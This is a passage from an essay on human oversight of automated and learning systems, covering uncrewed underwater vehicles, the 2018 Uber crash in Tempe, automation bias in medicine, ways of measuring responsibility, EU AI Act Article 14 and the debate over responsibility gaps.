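| 0.5 | 345 | 44 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 232 | 3 | 165 |

The middle setting has the highest success rate, but an owner might still prefer the most cautious one. A vehicle "missed" if it did not come within one metre of its last waypoint. That may not matter on a long survey, whereas a collision can destroy the vehicle. But the cautious controller strayed more than six metres from its path on average, which is too far for a camera that has to stay close to a pipeline. Someone has to choose the setting before the dive, based on what the vehicle is for.

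The simulation also gave the controllers exact information about the vehicle's position, its speed and the current around it. A real vehicle has to estimate all of these.

### Tests in real water

Most published tests of learned controllers in real water take place in small tanks or ponds. In *Learning to Swim* (2024), a robot in a tank recovered its position after someone pushed it with a stick. Its frozen controller had learned a cautious way of moving that worked well on average but could not adapt to particular conditions. The robot in *AquaOrbit* (2026) circled a target in a pond five metres long. Its cable carried only start and stop commands, so the robot handled all vision and steering on board.

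Roche, Van Mooy and colleagues (2026), in *CORL-AUV*, tested learned controllers in the sea. They trained the controllers entirely in simulation, then installed them on a 26-kilogram vehicle in a fairly calm part of Lameshur Bay in the US Virgin Islands. The controllers differed in how the simulator had calculated drag, the resistance of the water. For one controller, the simulator used a neural network trained on detailed calculations of how water flows around the vehicle. Over 15 four-metre stretches, that controller's median path-following error was 19% smaller than that of a controller trained with a common simplified formula, and it used its thrusters 31% less. This is good evidence that a controller can move from a simulator to the sea, but the test covered only 60 metres, and a vehicle that works alone for weeks may travel hundreds of kilometres.

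A further tank test showed the risk of approving a controller on its simulated score alone. The researchers added 0.9 kg to the vehicle's stern, about 3.5% of its weight. They had trained the controllers on variations meant to cover such a change. The controller with the detailed drag calculations reached all 15 waypoints. Another, whose drag figures came from measurements of the real vehicle, reached none, although it had scored well in simulation.

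None of these controllers kept learning in the water. Martinsen, Lekkas and colleagues (2020) tested continued learning at sea in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Tracking Control of USVs in Varying Operational Conditions*, but with ReVolt, an uncrewed surface vessel. People can watch such a vessel and reach it by radio if it learns something dangerous.

### Vehicles that work alone for weeks

Scientists have long sent underwater vehicles on missions without continuous supervision. Britain's National Oceanography Centre operates the Autosub family, including a long-range version that can work for weeks. Its operators give it waypoints and depths, and the software on board steers between them, which doesn't require a learned controller. When the vehicle surfaces, it can fix its position by satellite, send data and receive new instructions.

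Navies want much larger vehicles, and some of their projects are late. Boeing's Orca, for the US Navy, is about five years behind schedule, according to a government audit cited in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026). Australia is investing A$1.7 billion in Anduril's Ghost Shark (Shephard, *Could the Royal Navy’s Type 93 programme follow the Ghost Shark playbook?*). In March 2026 the US Navy also picked Anduril to develop an extra-large vehicle, after what Fletcher (2026, *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel*) calls the longest demonstration of its kind. France has ordered a large ocean-going vehicle from Naval Group, and sea trials are due to start in 2028 (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France tasks Naval Group to develop large oceangoing underwater drone*). China displayed two large models at a parade in September 2025, but Bruce Jones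 of the Brookings Institution told O'Connor that outsiders cannot be sure they are operational.

Public accounts of these vehicles focus on size, cost and cargo, and rarely explain what the software decides or whether any of it is learned. Even Excalibur, one of the better documented, is described mainly as hardware. It is 12 metres long and displaces 19 tonnes. According to the Royal Navy (2025), it is a demonstrator that will not perform operational duties. Naval Today's *UK’s first uncrewed submarine delivered* (2026) adds that the project is meant to build "trust in autonomy".

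On 13 September 2026, the Royal Navy's uncrewed submersible Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 torpedo at a test range in Scotland. The US Navy said the test proved that the weapon and the vehicle work together mechanically, electrically and in software (Barrett (2026), in *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible*). The test does not show that Excalibur can choose a target, or that either navy wants it to. But if a person must approve each shot, an armed vehicle has to stay in contact or regain it before firing.

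### Control by mission plan

A mission plan gives an underwater vehicle instructions for a period when nobody can send new ones. It typically sets a route, a maximum depth, a minimum height above the seabed, areas the vehicle must not enter and a time by which it must surface. It also specifies what to do after a leak, a low battery or a lost position. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the planner can exercise real control in advance through these instructions, provided they understand how the vehicle will act on them.

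A depth limit is much easier to enforce than a forbidden area. A pressure sensor measures depth directly, so a simple runtime guard can send the vehicle upward when it goes too deep, even if a learned controller is steering. Keeping out of a forbidden area requires knowing the vehicle's position, and satellite navigation does not work under water. The vehicle has to estimate its position by adding up its own movements, and small errors accumulate. If the estimate drifts by 0.5% of the distance travelled, it could be 500 metres off after 100 km. The planner would then need a margin of at least 500 metres around every forbidden area, or would have to make the vehicle surface more often to correct its position. A guard that uses the same wrong position as the controller will not detect that the vehicle has entered a forbidden area.

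Underwater vehicles usually respond to failure by surfacing. Designers often make them slightly buoyant, as Havenstrøm and colleagues assume in their simulation, so that they float up if they lose power. Many can also drop a weight. A learned controller may help a damaged vehicle that still has power. *Cross-platform Learning-based Fault Tolerant Surfacing Controller for Underwater Robots* (2025) reports tests on a robot with different combinations of its actuators disabled. The robot stayed steadier on its way up with the learned controller than with an ordinary controller, which failed to bring it to the surface in one scenario.

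But surfacing is not always safe. In 2005 scientists lost Autosub2 beneath Antarctica's Fimbul ice shelf, where a vehicle that floats upward meets ice. Surfacing can also endanger others. In 2001 the crewed American submarine *Greeneville* struck a Japanese training ship, the *Ehime Maru*, while demonstrating an emergency surfacing, killing nine people on the ship. A military vehicle that surfaces near an enemy may be captured. O'Connor reports that Iran claimed in September 2026 to have taken two American underwater vehicles in the Strait of Hormuz. The planner therefore has to choose a response to failure for each part of the route, such as returning to open water before surfacing if the vehicle is under ice.

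### Is it a vessel, and who keeps the lookout?

The international collision rules of 1972 apply to vessels, which they define as water craft used, or capable of being used, as a means of transportation on water. Excalibur carries payloads and can travel on the surface, so it is arguably a vessel. The argument is weaker for a small craft that carries only its own instruments and spends nearly all its time submerged.

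States have disagreed about the legal status of uncrewed underwater vehicles. In December 2016 the Chinese navy picked up a US Navy underwater glider in the South China Sea. The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", which another country may not seize. China described it as an unidentified device that could endanger shipping, and returned it within a week. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not settle whether such vehicles are immune, because it defines a warship as having a commanding officer and a crew under military discipline, and lawyers can dispute whether a crew on land is enough. Immunity also affects who can claim compensation after a collision, and a contractor that built the vehicle may have separate defences.

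Every vessel must keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing, and by all other available means suited to the conditions. The rule's drafters had people on a bridge in mind. An uncrewed vessel on the surface could send camera images and sound to a person on land. A submerged vehicle cannot do that, so its owner would have to argue that sonar and software keep a proper lookout. This matters most just before the vehicle surfaces, when it may come up under a small boat that is hard to hear because its engine is off.

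The mission plan must account for the seabed and comply with the law of the sea. In another country's territorial waters, submarines and other underwater vehicles have to travel on the surface and show their flag to have a right of innocent passage. A vehicle whose position estimate has drifted could break this rule without anyone knowing.

A new international code for autonomous ships leaves these questions about underwater vehicles open. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the code in May 2026 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026). IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to enter into force on 1 January 2032.

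The code covers cargo ships that fall under the main international convention on safety at sea. According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which analyses a late draft, it applies to remotely operated and autonomous ships even if they have crew on board. But it applies only to surface ships, and the convention generally excludes warships and cargo ships under 500 gross tonnage. Excalibur would be outside the code on all three grounds. For the ships it covers, the code keeps the master responsible at all times, even when the master is not on board, but this does not ensure that the master has a working connection to the ship.

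### The four control questions under water

A submarine's captain can change the boat's goals during a patrol, but the operator of an uncrewed vehicle has to set them before the dive or wait until the next contact to change them. If the vehicle has a learned controller, the engineers who chose its reward have already made some of the decisions, such as how far it may stray from its path to avoid an obstacle.

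On a crewed submarine, people order each change of depth and heading, and the autopilot carries it out. When an uncrewed vehicle is out of contact, its software determines every turn within its mission plan.

A submarine's crew can often correct a bad action in time, but the supervisor of an uncrewed vehicle may have to wait until it surfaces. If it surfaces every 12 hours and travels at 1.5 metres a second, it could go 65 km in the wrong direction before anyone can intervene. An onboard safeguard can respond much sooner, for example by stopping a dive that is too deep, but only to dangers that engineers thought of and the sensors can detect.

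Planners can predict an underwater vehicle's route fairly well in charted waters with known currents, but they can predict much less about how its learned controller will respond to an unfamiliar current or a shifted weight. They may not find out afterwards either, because a vehicle that sinks in deep water is usually lost along with its recordings, whereas investigators can usually recover a car's recordings after a crash.

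## When a supervising person has little real control

A ship's crew cannot stop a vehicle that is deep under water and out of contact. A driver with her foot above the brake or a doctor looking at a scan can act at once, but may have little more control than the crew does. Matthias argues that supervision fails when a machine has information its supervisor lacks or acts faster than the supervisor can.

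The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) had already described a further problem in control rooms whose automation did not learn from data. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch for failures and take over when one happens. An experienced operator brings an industrial process to a new level smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects back and forth. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator may become inexperienced again after years of watching. In a passage quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018), Bainbridge adds that a takeover usually means something is wrong, so the operator has to take unusual actions while out of practice.

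A more reliable machine makes this worse, because its operator gets less practice and has less reason to expect a failure.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car was approaching at 44 miles an hour. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise it, sat in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

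| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will carry on along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
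| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path. It can no longer steer around her, and holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, killing her |

The car's sensors detected Herzberg early enough for it to stop, which would have taken 2.1 seconds on that road. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect people to do this.

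Engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software gave the driver no warning when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not to make the impact less severe. At the grip police measured on that road, a full second of hard braking would have slowed the car by about 20 miles an hour.

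The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies were concerned that the two sets of radar would interfere and that the brakes could not handle competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate the system's performance. However, British researchers who repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy also found that the car stopped in time or slowed down a great deal.

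The car's software was bad at recognising objects, a task that makers usually give to trained networks. People at Uber, rather than a training process, made the decisions about braking, and they could foresee that the car would depend on its driver in an emergency.

### The driver and her employer

Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, the last time from about six seconds before the impact until one second before. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that this phone was on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on another phone, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

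The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, far longer than a remote assistant would have had. Vasquez therefore had some control, and gave it up by looking away.

Uber made it more likely that Vasquez would look away from the road. Until autumn 2017 each test car had two employees, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. A camera recorded her face, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash. Supervisors rarely checked any videos, yet in less than a year they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones, which suggests that the problem went beyond one careless employee.

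The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The agency called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it seems to work well. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

### The moral crumple zone

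Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, as Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that once Uber put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time.

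*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), published before the charge, uses the case as an example of a moral crumple zone, in which a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure. This protects the reputation of the technology and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish notes that Tempe's police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

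The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 fits the idea better than Vasquez's case. Operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and the operators relied on a misleading reading, whereas Vasquez could have seen the danger by looking up.

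She deserved some blame, but Elish's concept still explains what is wrong with how the case ended. Only the person nearest the crash was convicted, although others had switched off the Volvo's automatic braking, removed the second employee and left the videos unwatched.

Operators are not always blamed. Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Few people blamed the technicians, because months of inquiry had traced the accidents to the manufacturer's software before the press reported them. Elish is describing public perceptions of blame, which can influence courts but do not determine legal liability.

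### Doctors who follow wrong suggestions

Automation bias can also mislead people who, unlike Vasquez, are looking at the evidence. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw ratings that supposedly came from AI, but the researchers had chosen these ratings themselves. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

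| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group, with only five members, got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The radiologists knew they were in an experiment with no patient at risk, so they may have taken less care than usual. But good software is wrong far less often than the 12 times in 40 in this experiment, so doctors at work have even less reason to doubt it.

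Newer studies have tested two remedies, explanations and training. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues gave 220 doctors chest X-rays with AI advice. Some doctors saw a highlight on the part of the image that had supposedly led to the advice, while others saw similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, doctors who saw the highlight were correct 92.8% of the time and the others 85.3%. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time and the others 26.1%. Compared with showing similar images, highlighting made good advice more persuasive but did not help doctors recognise bad advice.

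*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half received accurate advice from a language model on six written cases, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% with accurate advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. Training did not prevent the wrong advice from lowering scores. It may have reduced the effect, but the study did not compare trained doctors with untrained ones.

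### Skill after routine use

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues looked for the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. Four Polish centres had begun to use software that marks possible polyps on the video during a colonoscopy. Doctors still did some colonoscopies without it, and the researchers compared those from the three months after the software arrived with unassisted ones from the three months before.

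Before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The researchers did not assign patients at random, and the patients examined without the software may have differed between the two periods. Three months is also a surprisingly short time in which to lose a skill acquired over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have searched less carefully because they had got used to the software pointing things out. Either a lost skill or a habit of inattention would be a problem for a hospital that relies on its doctors to work unaided when the software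 fails, though the habit would be easier to correct.

### How long a takeover takes

A driver who has stopped paying attention must notice a request to take over, look up, understand the traffic and then act. Eriksson and Stanton timed takeovers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), with 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles an hour. There was no danger, so they could take as long as they liked. Half took over within 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the road, and within 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. A maker can't plan around these times, because half the drivers took longer.

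People react faster in an emergency, but not necessarily well. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally made worse decisions. Uber's car sounded its alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for most people to react to any sound. According to Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, operators often have too little time when an autonomous system hands over control.

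Some drivers cannot respond to any warning. Viviani (2026) reports in *Dashcam* that a Tesla driver who hit a California police car and injured two people said he had been asleep with self-driving switched on.

### When people and machines do better together

Supervision can still help when the supervisor judges independently. Suppose software misses 10% of cancers and a doctor working alone misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated and either can flag a case, together they miss only 2%. If the doctor always follows the software, they miss 10%. Automation bias reduces the benefit of supervision by making her judgement less independent.

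Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This makes sense, because someone who is worse than the software at a task is usually also worse at judging when to overrule it.

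Breast screening shows that it matters whether radiologists form an opinion before or after they see the software's result. For *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection* (2025), Eisemann and colleagues followed 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists who chose to use the software found 17.6% more cancers than those who did not, without recalling more women for further tests. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software found it highly suspicious, she got a warning and could look again. She had already formed her own opinion, so the software could correct her without first influencing her. These warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists decided when to use the software, so the comparison is weaker than the randomised one in the Swedish MASAI trial, but both studies found more cancers with the software.

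Asking for the human opinion first has a drawback, however. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who had recorded their own answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right.

In other tasks it is better to let the machine intervene, as Auto GCAS does when a pilot has no time left to react.

### Measuring a person's share

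Managers often say that a person is "in the loop" without checking how much she affects the result. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate this. Their measure is the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's part is known:

human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome and Y is the automation's output. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has none. H(Z | Y) is how uncertain someone who knows Y still is about the outcome.

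Take a machine that answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. A supervisor follows it in 95% of cases and does the opposite in the other 5%, at random. The outcomes are also half "yes" and half "no", so H(Z) = 1. For someone who knows the machine's answer, the remaining uncertainty is

H(Z | Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286.

Her share is about 0.29. It would be 0.08 if she followed the machine 99% of the time, and zero if she always followed it, even though she would still press the button every time.

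Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon that identifies targets for an operator who has the final say. They assume that she uses the weapon's advice and her own observations as well as possible. When the weapon is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, her share falls below 20%. Her share is the same whether she must approve each attack or can only veto it, because the model leaves out time. But if she and the designers disagree about how bad it is to hit the wrong object, her share can rise even when the weapon is better at recognising targets, because she has good reason to rely on the weapon less.

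*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an operator in an Israeli cheese factory who starts flushing a milk tank with detergent when a sensor signals that it is empty. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors gives a false alarm, and flushing then ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Climbing up to check the tank costs 750 shekels in lost production if it is indeed empty.

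Suppose the operator thinks the tank still contains milk. He judges this correctly 90% of the time, but the sensor is so reliable that there is nevertheless a 99.8% chance the tank is empty. Checking it would cost 748 shekels on average, and flushing it without a check only 11. He should therefore always act on the alarm, which makes his share of the responsibility zero. Yet when the researchers described a case in which an operator had acted on a false alarm and ruined a tank of milk, his shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance and quality managers largely agreed.

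The managers' view had some merit. In the case they judged, the shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and they thought the operator should have asked him. A call would have cost much less than 750 shekels, though the calculation includes only flushing or climbing. But the factory has about 144 such alarms a day, and nobody can call a supervisor about every one.

The measure also does not show whether a person's interventions help. A supervisor who overrules 5% of the machine's answers at random has the same share as one who overrules 5% because they are wrong. Someone who always did the opposite of what the machine advised would score zero, because the machine's answer would still determine the outcome. The measure averages over many decisions by a machine whose behaviour does not change, so it cannot divide the blame for a single crash or account for a machine that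 keeps learning. It also does not separate the people behind the automation, such as the engineers who delayed Uber's brakes. It is useful mainly as a warning that an organisation should not present a person as a safeguard if their share is close to zero.

### Article 14 and the duty to oversee

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement. Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, says that makers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

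- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.

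These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act itself, which include safety components in road traffic management, and from August 2027 to AI in products that need outside assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

Much of the technology that is hardest to oversee falls outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, such as those in combat aircraft and naval submarines. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and civil aircraft, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules for them. In December 2025 the Commission proposed treating medical devices similarly.

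A city could probably meet the duty for learned traffic signals, because engineers have time to correct a bad plan. Hospitals also have time, but a radiologist may not recognise a wrong result, even with the power to reverse it. The article does not require a person to approve every output, so it would not necessarily forbid software that reports normal X-rays by itself. The hospital could instead rely on sample checks, as Nash and colleagues propose, and switch the software off if it got worse.

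If a machine acts too fast for anyone to correct, or cannot always stop safely, people have to oversee it mainly by deciding where and when it may operate. Article 14 allows for this by tying oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

A maker could follow the list closely by adding a stop button, warning about automation bias in the manual and offering a training course, and still leave the overseer with little control. The article sets no minimum time to react and no share of errors that an overseer must catch. Its word "effectively" could be read more strictly, as requiring makers to test the person and the machine together. Airports already do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and count how many the screeners find. A hospital could insert known mistakes among its software's suggestions and correct them before they reach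 a patient. If its doctors caught only one in five, as the inexperienced radiologists did, the hospital could not reasonably call their review effective oversight.

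## Whether learning machines leave no one responsible

A hospital cannot fairly blame its doctors for software errors that they had little chance of catching. The company that made the software might be to blame instead. But if the software learned its behaviour from data, the company may not have known what the software would do either. In that case, nobody may be responsible for the harm, which is the gap that Matthias describes.

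### The argument

Matthias's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for something only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine has this control over its particular acts.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Society will not give up learning machines, because simpler ones cannot do tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis.
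5. Some harms will therefore have no responsible person.

He leaves the third premise mostly unstated. He writes that some errors "must be attributed to the machine itself", but does not propose blaming it.

Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible, and the public shares the cost through taxes or insurance. He worries that such cases will multiply as learning machines spread, and that people will then blame someone who had no control. In one of his examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child. He asks whether to blame the manufacturer, the parents who switched it on, or nobody.

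In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and they could not predict what it would do after learning from experience. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Nobody can punish the weapon, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons, whereas Matthias thinks that society cannot do without learning machines.

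### Foreseeing a kind of harm

People often blame someone who did not foresee a particular harm but should have foreseen that kind of harm. The maker of the robot dog did not know that it would learn to gallop, but did know that it would try out new ways of moving in homes with small children, and could have limited its speed. Matthias comes close to accepting this in a footnote about his elevators, where he says that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without adequate warnings. He calls this "a different point", but it is the main point, because a maker's most important decisions are about what to sell and with which limits.

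Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who sends out a vehicle she can neither control nor predict and makes no effort to reduce the risks. If it injures bystanders, she is clearly to blame. A machine's autonomy does not excuse carelessness or malice, so a responsibility gap can arise only when everyone involved took proper care. Königs challenges those who believe in such gaps to describe conduct that would deserve blame if an ordinary machine caused the harm, but not if an autonomous one did. He thinks nobody has done so.

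His challenge can be answered, because Boeing's engineers could have found the fault in MCAS by reading the program, whereas reading a neural network's weights would not reveal a similar fault. An engineer who releases handwritten flight software without reading it is careless, but one who tests a network thoroughly and releases it without understanding its weights may have taken all the care she could. The resulting gap in responsibility is smaller than the one Matthias describes, because she still has to justify using a network for a task in which testing may not be enough.

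It is also unclear how much testing would be enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that engineers have established standards of care for bridges and buildings, while lawyers are still debating whether they can set similar standards for AI. Without such standards, it is hard to tell whether a maker has been careless.

Another objection is that the first premise sets too high a standard for responsibility. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) cites evidence from cognitive science that people have limited knowledge of what they are doing and limited control over it. If responsibility required full knowledge and control, hardly anyone would be responsible for ordinary actions. But people can feel the force of blame and change what they do. Vallor and Vierkant think the more serious gap concerns this ability, because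 people are vulnerable to one another in ways that machines are not.

### The decision to use the machine

Someone decides to put a learning machine into service and usually has control over that decision. Porter argues in a doctoral thesis that responsibility for unforeseen harm can be traced to the people who chose to delegate a task to the machine.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes two comparisons that support this view. People hold owners responsible for trained animals, and supervisors for employees whose work they direct. An owner who lets her dog off the lead near children is at fault even if she didn't know whom it would bite. But the comparisons are imperfect. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly how they behave, while a newly trained machine has no such record. An employee who ignores instructions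 can also take the blame herself, unlike a machine.

Sparrow compares programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving their care. This does not excuse programmers, because grown children take over that responsibility and a machine cannot. His comparison with child soldiers is better, because children can make decisions that their commander does not control but are too young to be blamed. Sparrow thinks that nobody may then be responsible for the deaths they cause. Most people would still blame the commander for arming them. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting child soldiers and using them in combat, a crime that does not depend on whether he controlled each child's actions.

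A person can be responsible for using a machine without being responsible for everything it does. Sparrow accepts that a commander who fires long-range artillery is responsible if a shell misses and kills the wrong people, because she accepted that risk. With a weapon that picks its own targets, he thinks it eventually becomes unfair to treat her as if she had chosen them. He is right that she should not be punished like an officer who orders a massacre, but she does deserve blame if she sent an unpredictable weapon to a place where soldiers were likely to surrender. The second premise is therefore often true of a machine's particular acts, but usually false of the risk someone takes by using it.

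This reply is weaker when many people each made a small part of the decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of an automated car whose behaviour depends on its driver, its manufacturer, several software companies, the drivers who supplied the data, and the agencies that set standards and regulate traffic. Each may have a reasonable excuse for a crash. Philosophers call this "the problem of many hands", and it also arises in large organisations that use no AI. Responsibility gaps can therefore arise without learning machines, but they may still be harmful, since people can reasonably object when a bureaucracy leaves nobody to blame.

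### Blaming the machine

*Instrumental Robots* gives the usual reason for the third premise, which is that only moral agents can be morally responsible, and current AI systems are at most "minimal agents", which act on their own to some degree. Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, restraining it or destroying it, but argues that none of these would punish the robot unless it suffered in a way that could make people sympathise. An army that built robots capable of such suffering would have to worry about their deaths as it does about soldiers' deaths, and avoiding soldiers' deaths was a main reason for building robots.

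Some philosophers reject this premise. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* explains that Christian List compares AI systems to organisations, which people hold responsible even though organisations have no feelings. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* also argues that a machine can deserve blame in a certain sense, and notes that writers mean different things by responsibility. Sparrow is mainly interested in punishment, while others mean a duty to explain and justify one's conduct.

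Comparing learning machines with organisations overlooks why it is useful to blame an organisation. A company has staff who can respond to a complaint, money to compensate the victim, and managers who can change its policies. If only the maker can correct a diagnostic model, blaming the model achieves nothing that blaming the maker would not. Whether the law should treat some machines as persons is a separate question.

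### Whether society has a choice

Matthias presents a choice between accepting the responsibility gap that learning machines create and giving the machines up. In practice, regulators can allow some uses and forbid others. California had allowed Waymo's cars on freeways and city streets, but in November 2026 it barred them from freeways only. The European proposal for aviation covers frozen models but not models that keep learning.

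In another footnote, Matthias himself says that society as a whole decides to accept a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. Legislators and regulators make much of that decision, so they should be able to explain why they allowed a particular machine. They would be at fault if they never asked for evidence that it was safe, but they are not to blame for every harm it causes.

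### Two patients with the same tumour

Two invented cases show how much difference it makes to responsibility when a machine keeps learning in use. In both, the maker has tested its diagnostic machine thoroughly, a hospital follows the manual, and a patient's rare lung tumour goes unnoticed for a year. The only relevant difference is whether the machine learned the harmful behaviour before or after its release.

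In the frozen-model case, diagnostic software misses a tumour on a patient's scan. This kind of tumour occurs in one of every 50,000 patients, and the maker tested the software on 20,000 scans. The chance that none of them showed such a tumour is (1 − 1/50,000)^20,000, or about 67%. The maker could not have predicted this particular miss, but it knew that the software would probably miss some rare tumours, and it warned the hospital of this. The hospital used the software because it found more cancers overall than doctors did without it.

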